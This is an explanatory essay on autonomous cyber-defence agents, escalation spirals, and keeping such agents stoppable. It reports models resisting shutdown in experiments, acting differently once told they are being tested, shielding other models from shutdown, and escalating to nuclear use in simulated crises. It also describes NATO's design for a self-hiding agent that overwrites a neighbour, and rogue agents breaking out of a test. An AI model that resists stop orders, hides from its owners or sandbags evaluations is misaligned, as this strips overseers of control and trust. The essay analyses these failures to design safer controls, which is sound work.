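Suppose two electricity companies share a data link, and each has a defensive agent that restricts traffic from a partner that behaves oddly. A faulty sensor at the first company sends garbled messages, so the second company's agent drops some of them. The first company's agent detects the dropped messages, treats them as a sign of an intruder at the second company and blocks part of the link. That block gives the second agent stronger evidence of an attack than the garbled messages did. The companies may end up disconnected from each other even though there was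 no intruder.

### How a small incident grows

Let the first action have force *a*, and suppose that each defender answers the other's last action with *k* times its force. After *n* replies the force is

*a* × *k*ⁿ.

The exchange dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The table starts from a force of 10, in arbitrary units.

| Rule for replying | 1st reply | 5th reply | 10th reply | 20th reply |
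| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *k* = 0.8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| *k* = 1.2 | 12 | 24.9 | 61.9 | 383 |
| *k* = 1.2, both sides capped at 50 | 12 | 24.9 | 50 | 50 |
| *k* = 1.2, but half the apparent threat fades before each reply | 6 | 0.8 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

The first two rules look much alike after one reply, so a short test could easily miss the difference. If the two sides have different values of *k*, the exchange grows when the product of those values is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If a defender answers with 0.8 times the force it receives and its opponent answers with 1.5 times, the exchange grows, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. If the defender lowers its multiplier to 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies out, whatever the opponent intended.

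A cap limits the force but does not end the exchange. It limits both sides even if only one has it. If one defender never goes above 50, the other never goes above 60.

A delay before each reply gives people time to step in but doesn't change how many replies it takes to reach a given force. At *k* = 1.2, the force grows a thousandfold in 38 replies, which takes 38 seconds at one reply per second and 19 hours if each side waits half an hour before replying. Waiting can also lower *k* if the apparent threat fades, as in the last row. Against a real intruder, however, waiting incurs the loss *L* from the earlier rule for acting without approval.

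### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have been reacting to one another for longer in financial markets than in computer security. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The two US market regulators concluded that one large sale had set off the fall, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The trader could have managed the sale personally, but used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

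That rule is sensible on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. It failed because much of the volume came from other programs trading with one another. Futures prices fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, in what the regulators compared to a game of hot potato, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

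Those 27,000 contracts were about 49% of all trading, so the total was about 55,000. Under the 9% rule, the original seller was supposed to sell about 5,000 more contracts in response to those 14 seconds of trading, although the high-frequency traders had bought a net total of only about 200. Trading between the programs therefore increased the rate at which the original seller was supposed to sell.

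At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that ran the futures market, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard acts when waiting orders would push the price too far at once. During the pause, traders could enter and change orders but not trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The large sale continued for several more minutes while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on anyone finding the program and switching it off.

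Nobody can investigate a trade in five seconds, but people had kept some control by deciding in advance how fast a price could move before trading stopped. They did not need to know which trades were mistaken. This form of oversight takes less work than approving every action, and it avoids the fatigue that undermines review in security operations centres.

CME credited the pause with bringing buyers back. The timing supports this, but CME was praising its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered anyway. The pause covered only one market, and the regulators identified a second crisis in individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that exchanges later had to halt trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

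Networks are harder to pause than markets. An exchange handles every trade in its market and can stop them all, but nobody can do the same across the internet, so each organisation would have to build the pause into its own agents. Stopping trade for five seconds also does little harm, whereas stopping a defence completely could free an intruder. A sensible pause would therefore block new disruptive actions but keep already isolated systems isolated.

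### RAND's war game with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game run by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, in which armed forces made decisions at machine speed. In the scenario, China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Once people died in the simulated fighting, it became "a different game", Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another without anybody much caring. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended and could not manage.

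The game used no real autonomous weapons, so people decided how the machines would behave. It shows that people who study war find such a spiral plausible, but not how often one would happen.

Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve, which bears on the fourth premise of the argument about rogue agents, that authority is hard to take back. An opponent who sees greater autonomy as a sign of determination could see a later reduction as weakness. The US Air Force took firing authority away from Patriot units quickly in 2003, but it was not trying to show resolve to an opponent who was watching that setting. A government that announced automatic cyber retaliation to frighten its rivals might find the policy much harder to withdraw.

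### Language models in simulated crises

Later researchers let language models make the decisions. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

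*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared simulated players with 107 human experts in a fictional US–China crisis. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour.

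The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ran from surrender to full nuclear war.

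In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. "Strategic" in the table refers to attacks on an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
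| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. In the response model, *k* was seldom low enough for the exchange to die out. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave differently under it, and time pressure is the usual reason for giving a defensive agent its authority.

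Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Similarly, a neighbour could see a disconnection caused by a false positive in network defence without knowing that it was a mistake. The games did not test whether the two sides could have recovered from these accidents, because both games ended immediately, as the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out.

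### Whether the models or the games cause the escalation

The scoring in Payne's simulation encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules therefore rewarded a *k* above 1. A player that made concessions would usually lose territory, and the territory score did not count deaths. A model's refusal to concede may reflect these rules more than its own tendencies.

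League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report a small test that supports this objection. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, and did so again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. Because each version was run only a few times, the result is more a lead for further research than a finding. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs to separate the effect of the objective from that of the menu.

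Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because published work on nuclear strategy, which is in their training data, contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. They also object that games between models reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That objection is strong when the games are used to predict human wars, but it matters less here because the concern is how the software itself behaves.

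Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the opponent and the score. They asked eight models to choose a response in 76 crisis scenarios, with different real countries in the leading role, and repeated every question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses, and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22%. This seems to contradict Payne's 95%, but his figure counts whole games. His games lasted about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

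1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

An occasional extreme choice can therefore become common over a long exchange. The remaining gap between 47% and 95% probably comes from differences in scoring and scenarios, and from how the models react to each other.

The same benchmark gives a reason to doubt that a model has a stable *k*. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues, who cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

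Models may also hold back when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. A company that measures how forcefully its defensive agent responds should therefore not rely on a test that the agent can recognise.

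None of these experiments involved defending a network, and an agent that isolates laptops cannot launch a nuclear strike. The finding most likely to apply to network defence is that an agent's objectives and scoring affect escalation. An agent rewarded for every attacker it drives out has a reason to respond more forcefully than one that must also keep its own and its neighbours' services running.

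### MonsterMind and the innocent relay

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind in an interview with James Bamford for Wired. MonsterMind would look for patterns in internet traffic that suggested a foreign cyberattack and block the attack automatically. It could also strike back without human involvement. Snowden described it as still in development, and the NSA has not publicly confirmed ever using such a system.

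Snowden's main objection was that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. If nine in ten attacks arrive through hijacked machines, a system that always strikes the apparent source hits an innocent owner's machine nine times out of ten, even if it never mistakes harmless traffic for an attack.

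The July intrusion at Hugging Face shows how easily this could happen with rogue agents. If Hugging Face had automatically struck back at the machine attacking it, it could have damaged the organisation whose test application the agents had taken over, while the agents continued from elsewhere.

A relay also lets an attacker start a fight between two defenders by sending only the first action. If both defenders strike back automatically and the product of their *k* values is above 1, their exchange grows even after the attacker has stopped. A rogue agent could cause this unintentionally by using one country's computers to break into another's.

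### Blocking and striking back across borders

Blocking traffic inside one's own network is much safer than acting in somebody else's. The owner has the right to do it and can usually reverse it. It is also limited, because a defender can do no more to a connection than cut it. In the electricity companies example, the spiral stops once both have closed the link. Counterattacks have no such limit, since each side can move on to new targets.

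That cap may still be too high. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, Balsillie Papers, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system defending an electricity grid isolates part of a substation's network within milliseconds and reroutes its control traffic. Each step makes sense locally, but the effects could disrupt a neighbouring country's grid before anyone there receives a warning. The neighbour might take this for a hostile act, even though no person had decided to affect it. Fully autonomous systems of this kind are mostly still at the concept stage, according to the paper.

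Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators define in advance which actions a system may take alone, which equipment it must never touch and how long its actions may last unless a person renews them. The system would hand control to a person if it had acted for too long, its confidence was too low, or the risk or the effects on outsiders were too great. It could continue with reduced authority until somebody answered.

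The limit on outside effects is the hardest to apply, because a company often does not know what its neighbours depend on, and without that its agent cannot estimate an effect to compare with the threshold. The paper's proposal for agreements between neighbouring operators is more promising than leaving the estimate to the agent. Two grid companies could agree beforehand which links either may cut, for how long, and whom to notify. An automatic notice would also let the neighbour's system treat the loss of a link as a precaution instead of an attack, which lowers that system's *k*. The companies would have to authenticate these notices, or an intruder could forge one to disguise a real attack.

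Acting in another organisation's network raises the same problems of consent and unpredictable damage as Welchia did, and the network's owner, or the owner's government, may retaliate. A person should therefore decide whether to act, partly because the delay slows escalation.

### Whether anyone can deter a rogue agent

Supporters of automatic retaliation can argue that it discourages attacks. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, define deterrence as using retaliatory threats to dissuade an adversary from attacking. This works only if the adversary knows about the threat, believes it, cares about the penalty and can hold back. Governments usually meet these conditions, as do many criminals.

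A rogue agent could probably understand a threat, since the models in Payne's games discussed credibility and resolve at length. But those models seldom backed down, even when playing leaders whose countries were at stake. It is also unclear what a rogue agent would treat as a penalty. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were after a benchmark score, so losing one hijacked machine would have been an obstacle for them to get around. The threat of a zero score might have influenced them more, but only OpenAI could have carried it out.

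Copying makes punishment weaker still. If a population of 1,000 copies doubled every three days, it would replace a destroyed copy in about six minutes. An agent that existed in only a few copies and acted to preserve itself might be easier to deter, but a defender would seldom know it was facing one. Legal liability is more likely to deter the companies that build and run agents.

A counterattack on a rogue agent is mainly useful if it disables or slows the agent. This removes one common reason for hitting back harder than the original attack, which is to influence an adversary's next decision. Instead, the defender can often ask the relay's owner or hosting company to disconnect the machine. This may take hours, but it stops the machine's traffic without a break-in, and the owner may be able to say where the agent came from.

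## A NATO research group's design for a defence agent that protects itself

In 2016 NATO set up a research group to design a software agent that could defend a military vehicle's computers without human help. The group expected enemy malware to get into those computers and look for the agent, so the agent would have to hide from the malware and protect itself. If the agent went wrong, those same abilities might make it hard for its owners to switch it off.

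*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the design in general terms, so that different countries could build agents that work together. It assumes that the enemy will often jam a vehicle's radio, or that commanders will order radio silence to avoid detection. Soldiers on board will seldom have the skills or the time to fight malware, and a drone has nobody on board. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Théron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) adds that human operators could not react fast enough. Speed, the first premise of the argument about rogue agents, is therefore only part of the reason for removing human control here, because an agent that nobody could reach would have to work alone even against a slow attack.

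### How the agent works

The agent has five main functions:

1. **Sensing.** It collects data about the vehicle's computers and about itself, and looks for patterns that suggest an attack.
2. **Planning.** It draws up possible responses and chooses one, taking into account its goals, the risks and the rules of engagement.
3. **Collaboration.** It consults other agents, a control centre or a person if it cannot decide alone.
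4. **Action.** It carries out the plan, monitors the effects and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong.
5. **Learning.** It uses the results to improve the other functions.

In one of the group's examples, malware enters a parked vehicle from maintenance equipment and starts scanning for other systems. An agent notices the scan and warns the agents on those systems. When the malware changes a file in the battle management system, a second agent reports the change, and a third stops the radio system from accepting new settings. The agents then isolate their systems and begin repairs, and the maintenance team finds the malware.

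The designers left open how much the agent should learn during a mission. It could learn nothing, collect information for later, or change its own goals and policies as it went along. The last option is the most flexible, but by the end of the mission the agent may differ from the one its owners tested.

The agent hides by running outside the operating system it protects, so malware that controls the operating system cannot detect it or shut it down. It disguises its messages as ordinary traffic, and the network address of its control centre keeps changing. These measures would also hinder its owners. An administrator who logs in to the operating system as usual could not stop the agent either, and would need a separate way to reach it.

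### Twenty-eight seconds without an answer

An appendix to the report follows an imaginary agent, Blue-17, which defends a device such as a soldier's phone. The times are only illustrative.

| Seconds | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | It asks its control centre for instructions |
| 3 | It has no answer, so it asks two neighbouring agents |
| 12 | It still has no answer, and diverts the malware into a decoy system |
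| 23 | A reply arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 disables Blue-23 and then replaces it with a copy of itself |

The control centre has less than three seconds to reply before Blue-17 turns elsewhere, and less than 12 seconds before it acts. Nobody there could make a considered decision in that time, even with a working radio. The decoy is a cautious choice because Blue-17 has not confirmed that the suspect program is malware and can use the decoy to watch what it does.

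Blue-17's action against Blue-23 is harder to defend. Blue-17 concludes that its neighbour may be compromised, then treats this as a fact without new evidence. An invalid signature is weak evidence of compromise. An attacker who had taken over Blue-23 might well have its signing key and could sign messages correctly, while somebody without the key could have sent the bad message in Blue-23's name. An enemy could use such messages to make healthy agents overwrite one another. If Blue-17 were the faulty agent, the same procedure would let it replace its healthy neighbours with copies of itself.

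Elsewhere in the report, the group limits the agent's destructive actions to the computer it runs on. In the story the designers use to show how the agent should work, Blue-17 appears to break that rule within half a minute.

### What the designers said about trust and control

Kott and colleagues wanted a human controller to be able to observe the agent, direct it and change its software. The agent should also report, on request, the data people need to judge whether it is trustworthy. But the controller has these powers only when circumstances permit. In another example, an agent asks the control centre whether to delete a suspicious application. If it receives an authenticated order, it checks whether it can carry the order out, then replies that it will or explains why it cannot. If it receives no order, it decides for itself.

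This is approval by default, which security operations centres drift into when they have too many alerts. Here the enemy can cause it by jamming the radio, and so can choose when to remove the human from the decision.

The group's open research questions included how and why to overrule an agent's goals, and when an agent should switch to a fail-safe mode. Its plan for further work started with planning and learning. Human interaction and trustworthiness came in a third phase, about five years later. That order is convenient for engineers, but it means adding human control to an agent that already works without it.

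By 2023 Kott was more sceptical about human intervention. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, Kott (2023) compares the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. A passenger who grabs the wheel will probably do worse than the car, and Kott thinks people are even less suited to fast cyber defence than to driving. He argues that supervisors should instead deliberately change the agent's goals and constraints while it runs. In exceptional cases the agent might contact a person, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

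The comparison is convincing for individual actions but less so for the decision to stop. A passenger who could not steer around a pedestrian can still decide not to use a car that keeps hitting pedestrians. Similarly, OpenAI could have stopped the July intrusion at Hugging Face by ending the test, without reviewing each action.

Engineers have built parts of the design. Kott describes a prototype, AICAproto21, that responded to a reported attack with a defensive action, and another group's "sentinel" agents, which monitor a system and locate attacks. He describes no test of whether operators could stop an agent that was hiding and defending itself. The design is evidence that engineers saw a need for such an agent, but not that anyone has lost control of one.

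### Locks on ordinary security products

Commercial security products have a milder form of this conflict between tamper resistance and correctability. Intruders often try to switch off a computer's protection first, so Microsoft Defender's tamper protection feature prevents programs, and even the computer's own administrator, from turning off its main defences. The organisation's security administrators can still turn them off from a central console. CrowdStrike's Falcon can require a code from its console before anyone removes it from a computer.

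The lock works because the owner controls it from a console, and an intruder who controls a laptop does not control that console. The lock checks only whether an order comes from an authorised account, not whether the order is wise.

The administrator's account then becomes the weak point. An attacker who steals it can switch off the protection on every machine or use the product to disconnect them all. The attacker might also remove the other administrators, leaving the organisation with a tamper-resistant defence that only the attacker could control. OpenAI's agents came close to this kind of access in July, when they read secrets that included credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

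### When an agent should obey a stop order

An agent that can reason might try to protect its owners from a stolen account by judging each stop order for itself. Let *q* be the chance that an order is forged. Let *L* now stand for the loss from obeying a forged order, and *M* for the loss from ignoring a genuine one. Obeying has an expected cost of *q* × *L*, and ignoring the order has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *M*. Obeying is better only when

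*q* < *M* / (*M* + *L*).

Suppose that obeying a forged order would let criminals encrypt a company's network, at a cost of $9.9 million, and that ignoring a genuine order would let a faulty agent go on disconnecting laptops, at a cost of $100,000. *L* is 99 times *M*, so the limit is 1%. If the agent estimates a 2% chance of forgery, obeying costs $198,000 on average and ignoring the order costs $98,000. The agent would be right, on these figures, to ignore the order, and it would do so even though the order was 98% likely to be genuine.

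But the agent has to estimate *M*. People usually send a genuine stop order because they think the agent has gone wrong, and an agent that has gone wrong may not know it. If it is deleting the company's backups because it believes they contain malware, the true *M* might be $20 million. Ignoring the order would then cost an average of $19.6 million, but the agent would still calculate a saving.

An agent that must obey any authenticated order avoids this error but gives up the saving in ordinary cases. In this example, the company should prefer the obedient agent if more than about 1 in 200 genuine orders concern an agent that is doing $20 million of damage, and few companies could be confident that the proportion is lower.

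An attacker could also exploit the calculation without stealing a key, by sending a few obvious forgeries. The agent might then conclude that somebody was faking its orders and ignore its owners as well. If the agent must obey, its owners can concentrate on making forgery difficult.

They can also make a forged order less harmful. A stop order could leave infected machines isolated, like the pause suggested earlier for automated defences. If that reduces *L* to $990,000, the limit rises from 1% to about 9%, so even an agent that did the calculation would obey in many more cases.

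### The off-switch game and the corrigibility problem

The AI safety paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the same choice more abstractly. In it, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of bringing the human $10 and a 40% chance of costing the human $10. Acting at once is worth $2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, and waiting is worth $6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

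That reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the robot is right with probability *p*, the gain and the loss are equal, and the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is better than acting only when

*e* < 1 − *p*.

A robot that is 60% sure should tolerate a human who is wrong up to 40% of the time, while one that is 98% sure should tolerate an error rate of only 2%. A forged stop order has the same effect as a human mistake, and Kott expects people to make many mistakes in cyber defence. A confident defensive agent that reasoned this way would often keep going after being told to stop.

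The result also depends on the robot already trying to serve the human, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), errors in an agent's model of what people want can remove its incentive to follow stop orders. As with *M*, the agent may misjudge the very thing that the order is meant to correct.

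Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though it would normally have an incentive to resist. Such a system should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and should not deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

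That ability would be hard to preserve in an agent like Blue-17, which copies itself to other machines, because every copy has to keep a working stop mechanism. One proposal is to give an agent extra reward equal to whatever it loses by shutting down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a simple version of this can leave the agent with a reason to turn itself into one without an off switch.

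### Shutdown experiments

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether existing models would let somebody shut them down. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a trial as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

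Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each set of instructions. This test was scored more strictly, with anything except an immediate shutdown counted as a failure.

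| Instructions | Grok 4: avoided shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not shut down at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about accepting shutdown | 88–95% | 93% |
| Accept shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else | 2% | 0% |

Gemini still complied every time in two other cases: when the message added that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came after it had finished its task. These results are good evidence that the model was acting to complete its task and had no strong drive to survive. An agent that resists shutdown to finish a task is still a concern. According to one reply to the Google DeepMind post, clear instructions can suppress individual cases of such reasoning without removing the reasoning itself.

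It is also harder to give a defensive agent unambiguous instructions. The NATO design requires the agent to protect itself, which nobody had asked Gemini to do. Its operators would have to explain that it should resist everyone who tries to stop it except them, and it would have to tell them apart from an enemy impersonating them. Training could also encourage the agent to resist in ways that nobody had instructed it to.

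Thorstad also objects that the task involved no serious harm, that it was only one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. The evidence is thin for his purpose, which is to assess whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But a security team only needs to know whether every copy of its agent will stop. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 10,000 computers, that would leave 30 agents running.

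These models all date from 2025. A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), is closer to the problem of a defensive agent. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work, and the agent can check the request's signature before deciding whether to stop. A good agent should therefore stop for a genuine order and carry on after a forged one. The reasons agents give for not complying include putting their task first, which fits Google DeepMind's explanation.

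Agents may also be unreliable at stopping each other. Fortune (2026) reported in April on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, a company that makes one agent responsible for switching off another should have a backup that doesn't involve a model.

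### A proposed law requiring an off switch

A Democrat and a Republican introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the models down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do these things after a serious incident, which could include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. A company could appeal the order but would have to obey it in the meantime, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill therefore treats companies much like the agent that must obey any authenticated order.

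The bill would also have the government consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That is sensible for defensive agents, since a hospital whose agent suddenly stops needs another defence.

The requirement applies only to companies that offer their models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers to defend itself, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, and the model's developer could not stop that copy. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the July intrusion would have counted.

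### Stop channels, key holders and expiring authority

Even if a law requires an off switch, engineers must build one that the owner can use but an intruder cannot. The most dependable kind works without the agent's cooperation. If the agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), the owner can halt that machine from outside. The owner can also cancel the credentials that let the agent act on other systems. Both methods should use accounts the agent cannot read and ordinary administrators do not use day to day.

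Adding a second channel gives an attacker another target. Requiring several people to approve a stop order makes forgery harder but may delay a genuine order. Suppose each key holder is unreachable 10% of the time, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others.

| Who can stop the agent | Owner cannot stop it in time | Attacker can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
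| One key holder | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two together | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three key holders is better on both counts than relying on one, but the advantage depends on the keys being independent. If all three people sign in through the same system, one break-in may expose every key, and if they all work the same shift, nobody may be available at night.

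The agent's authority could also expire unless somebody renews it. A faulty agent's credentials would then stop working even if the owner could not reach it. However, an attacker could disable the defence by blocking the renewal, without having to forge an order. The period has to be longer than any likely loss of contact. If a vehicle may be out of contact for six hours, its agent needs at least six hours of authority. In that time, Blue-17 could repeat its 28-second sequence about 770 times. For a company with a reliable network, an hour might be enough.

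Expiry therefore best suits the most disruptive powers. A vehicle's agent could keep, for the whole mission, the power to divert malware into a decoy, but lose the power to overwrite other agents once its control centre has failed to answer for ten seconds. Under that rule, Blue-17 could only have left Blue-23 alone or stopped trusting its messages.

A stop order also has to reach every copy. OpenAI needed ten days to find all the running versions of its research model on its own computers, and those versions were not designed to hide. The owner of a stealthy agent should keep a register of its copies outside the agent's control and regularly practise stopping them all. RAND's doubts about kill switches concern a defender that would spread much further, across systems its operators do not own.

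## The hunter/killer AI examined by RAND in 2025

In November 2025 Vermeer considered what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. One option was to release what he called a hunter/killer AI, which would also spread from system to system, find the rogue AI and remove it. Nobody is known to have built one. It is close to the extreme case of defenders handing authority to AI, because it would act at machine speed on computers that its operators do not own.

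### Why AI tools looked comparatively promising

Vermeer compared AI tools with two other options that might have a global effect. One was for the United States to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

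The other option was to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of its address directory are headquartered in the United States, so the US government might be able to disable the directory. But people need the directory more than a capable AI does, because an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting more than 1,000 exchange points as well as private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, which would still have to be removed.

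AI tools offered a way to remove a rogue AI without wrecking the infrastructure that people depend on. Vermeer thought they were more likely to work than the other options, but those were weak, and AI tools were still highly speculative. He considered only options with global reach, so he excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he expected these to be critical to any overall strategy.

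### Digital vermin and the optional kill switch

One of the two AI tools is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and waste processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would not look for the rogue AI, but they would have to break into computers, keep running there, and modify themselves to suit new machines and survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Unlike Welchia, which overloaded networks by accident, vermin would deliberately overload computers, including those the rogue AI had never reached.

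Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch so that people could get rid of the vermin after the crisis, but he treats it as optional. Stopping the rogue AI might matter so much that recovery could wait. The rogue AI might also find the switch and use it against the vermin, as an enemy might forge a stop order to the NATO group's agent.

Both reasons assume that officials know they are facing a rogue AI. Suppose that vermin without a switch would prevent 100 units of harm if a rogue AI is responsible for the crisis, and would do 50 units of harm if it is not. Adding a switch cuts the harm from a mistaken release to 5, because operators can recall the vermin. It also cuts the benefit to 80, because the rogue AI may find the switch. If *p* is the chance that a rogue AI is responsible, leaving out the switch is better only when

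100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 80*p* − 5(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above 69%. Even this is generous to vermin without a switch, since it counts no harm from the ones still running after they have won.

### Why effectiveness and control may conflict

A hunter/killer AI would need the same ability as a rogue AI to break into systems and stay there. Vermeer assumes it would have this ability, because somebody would already have built a rogue AI that did. The hunter would also have to defeat an adaptable opponent with significant computing resources while remaining under human control or effectively aligned with people.

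Vermeer suspects that no hunter could both defeat a rogue AI and stay under human control. The rogue AI acts without restrictions, so a hunter may need the same independence to compete with it, and guardrails strong enough to control the hunter may make it lose. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, goes further in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), arguing that an effective hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI. Vermeer also classifies the hunter as an AI tool, which he defines as a narrow model whose agency people have removed or restricted. That hardly describes a system that can outwit an unrestricted opponent.

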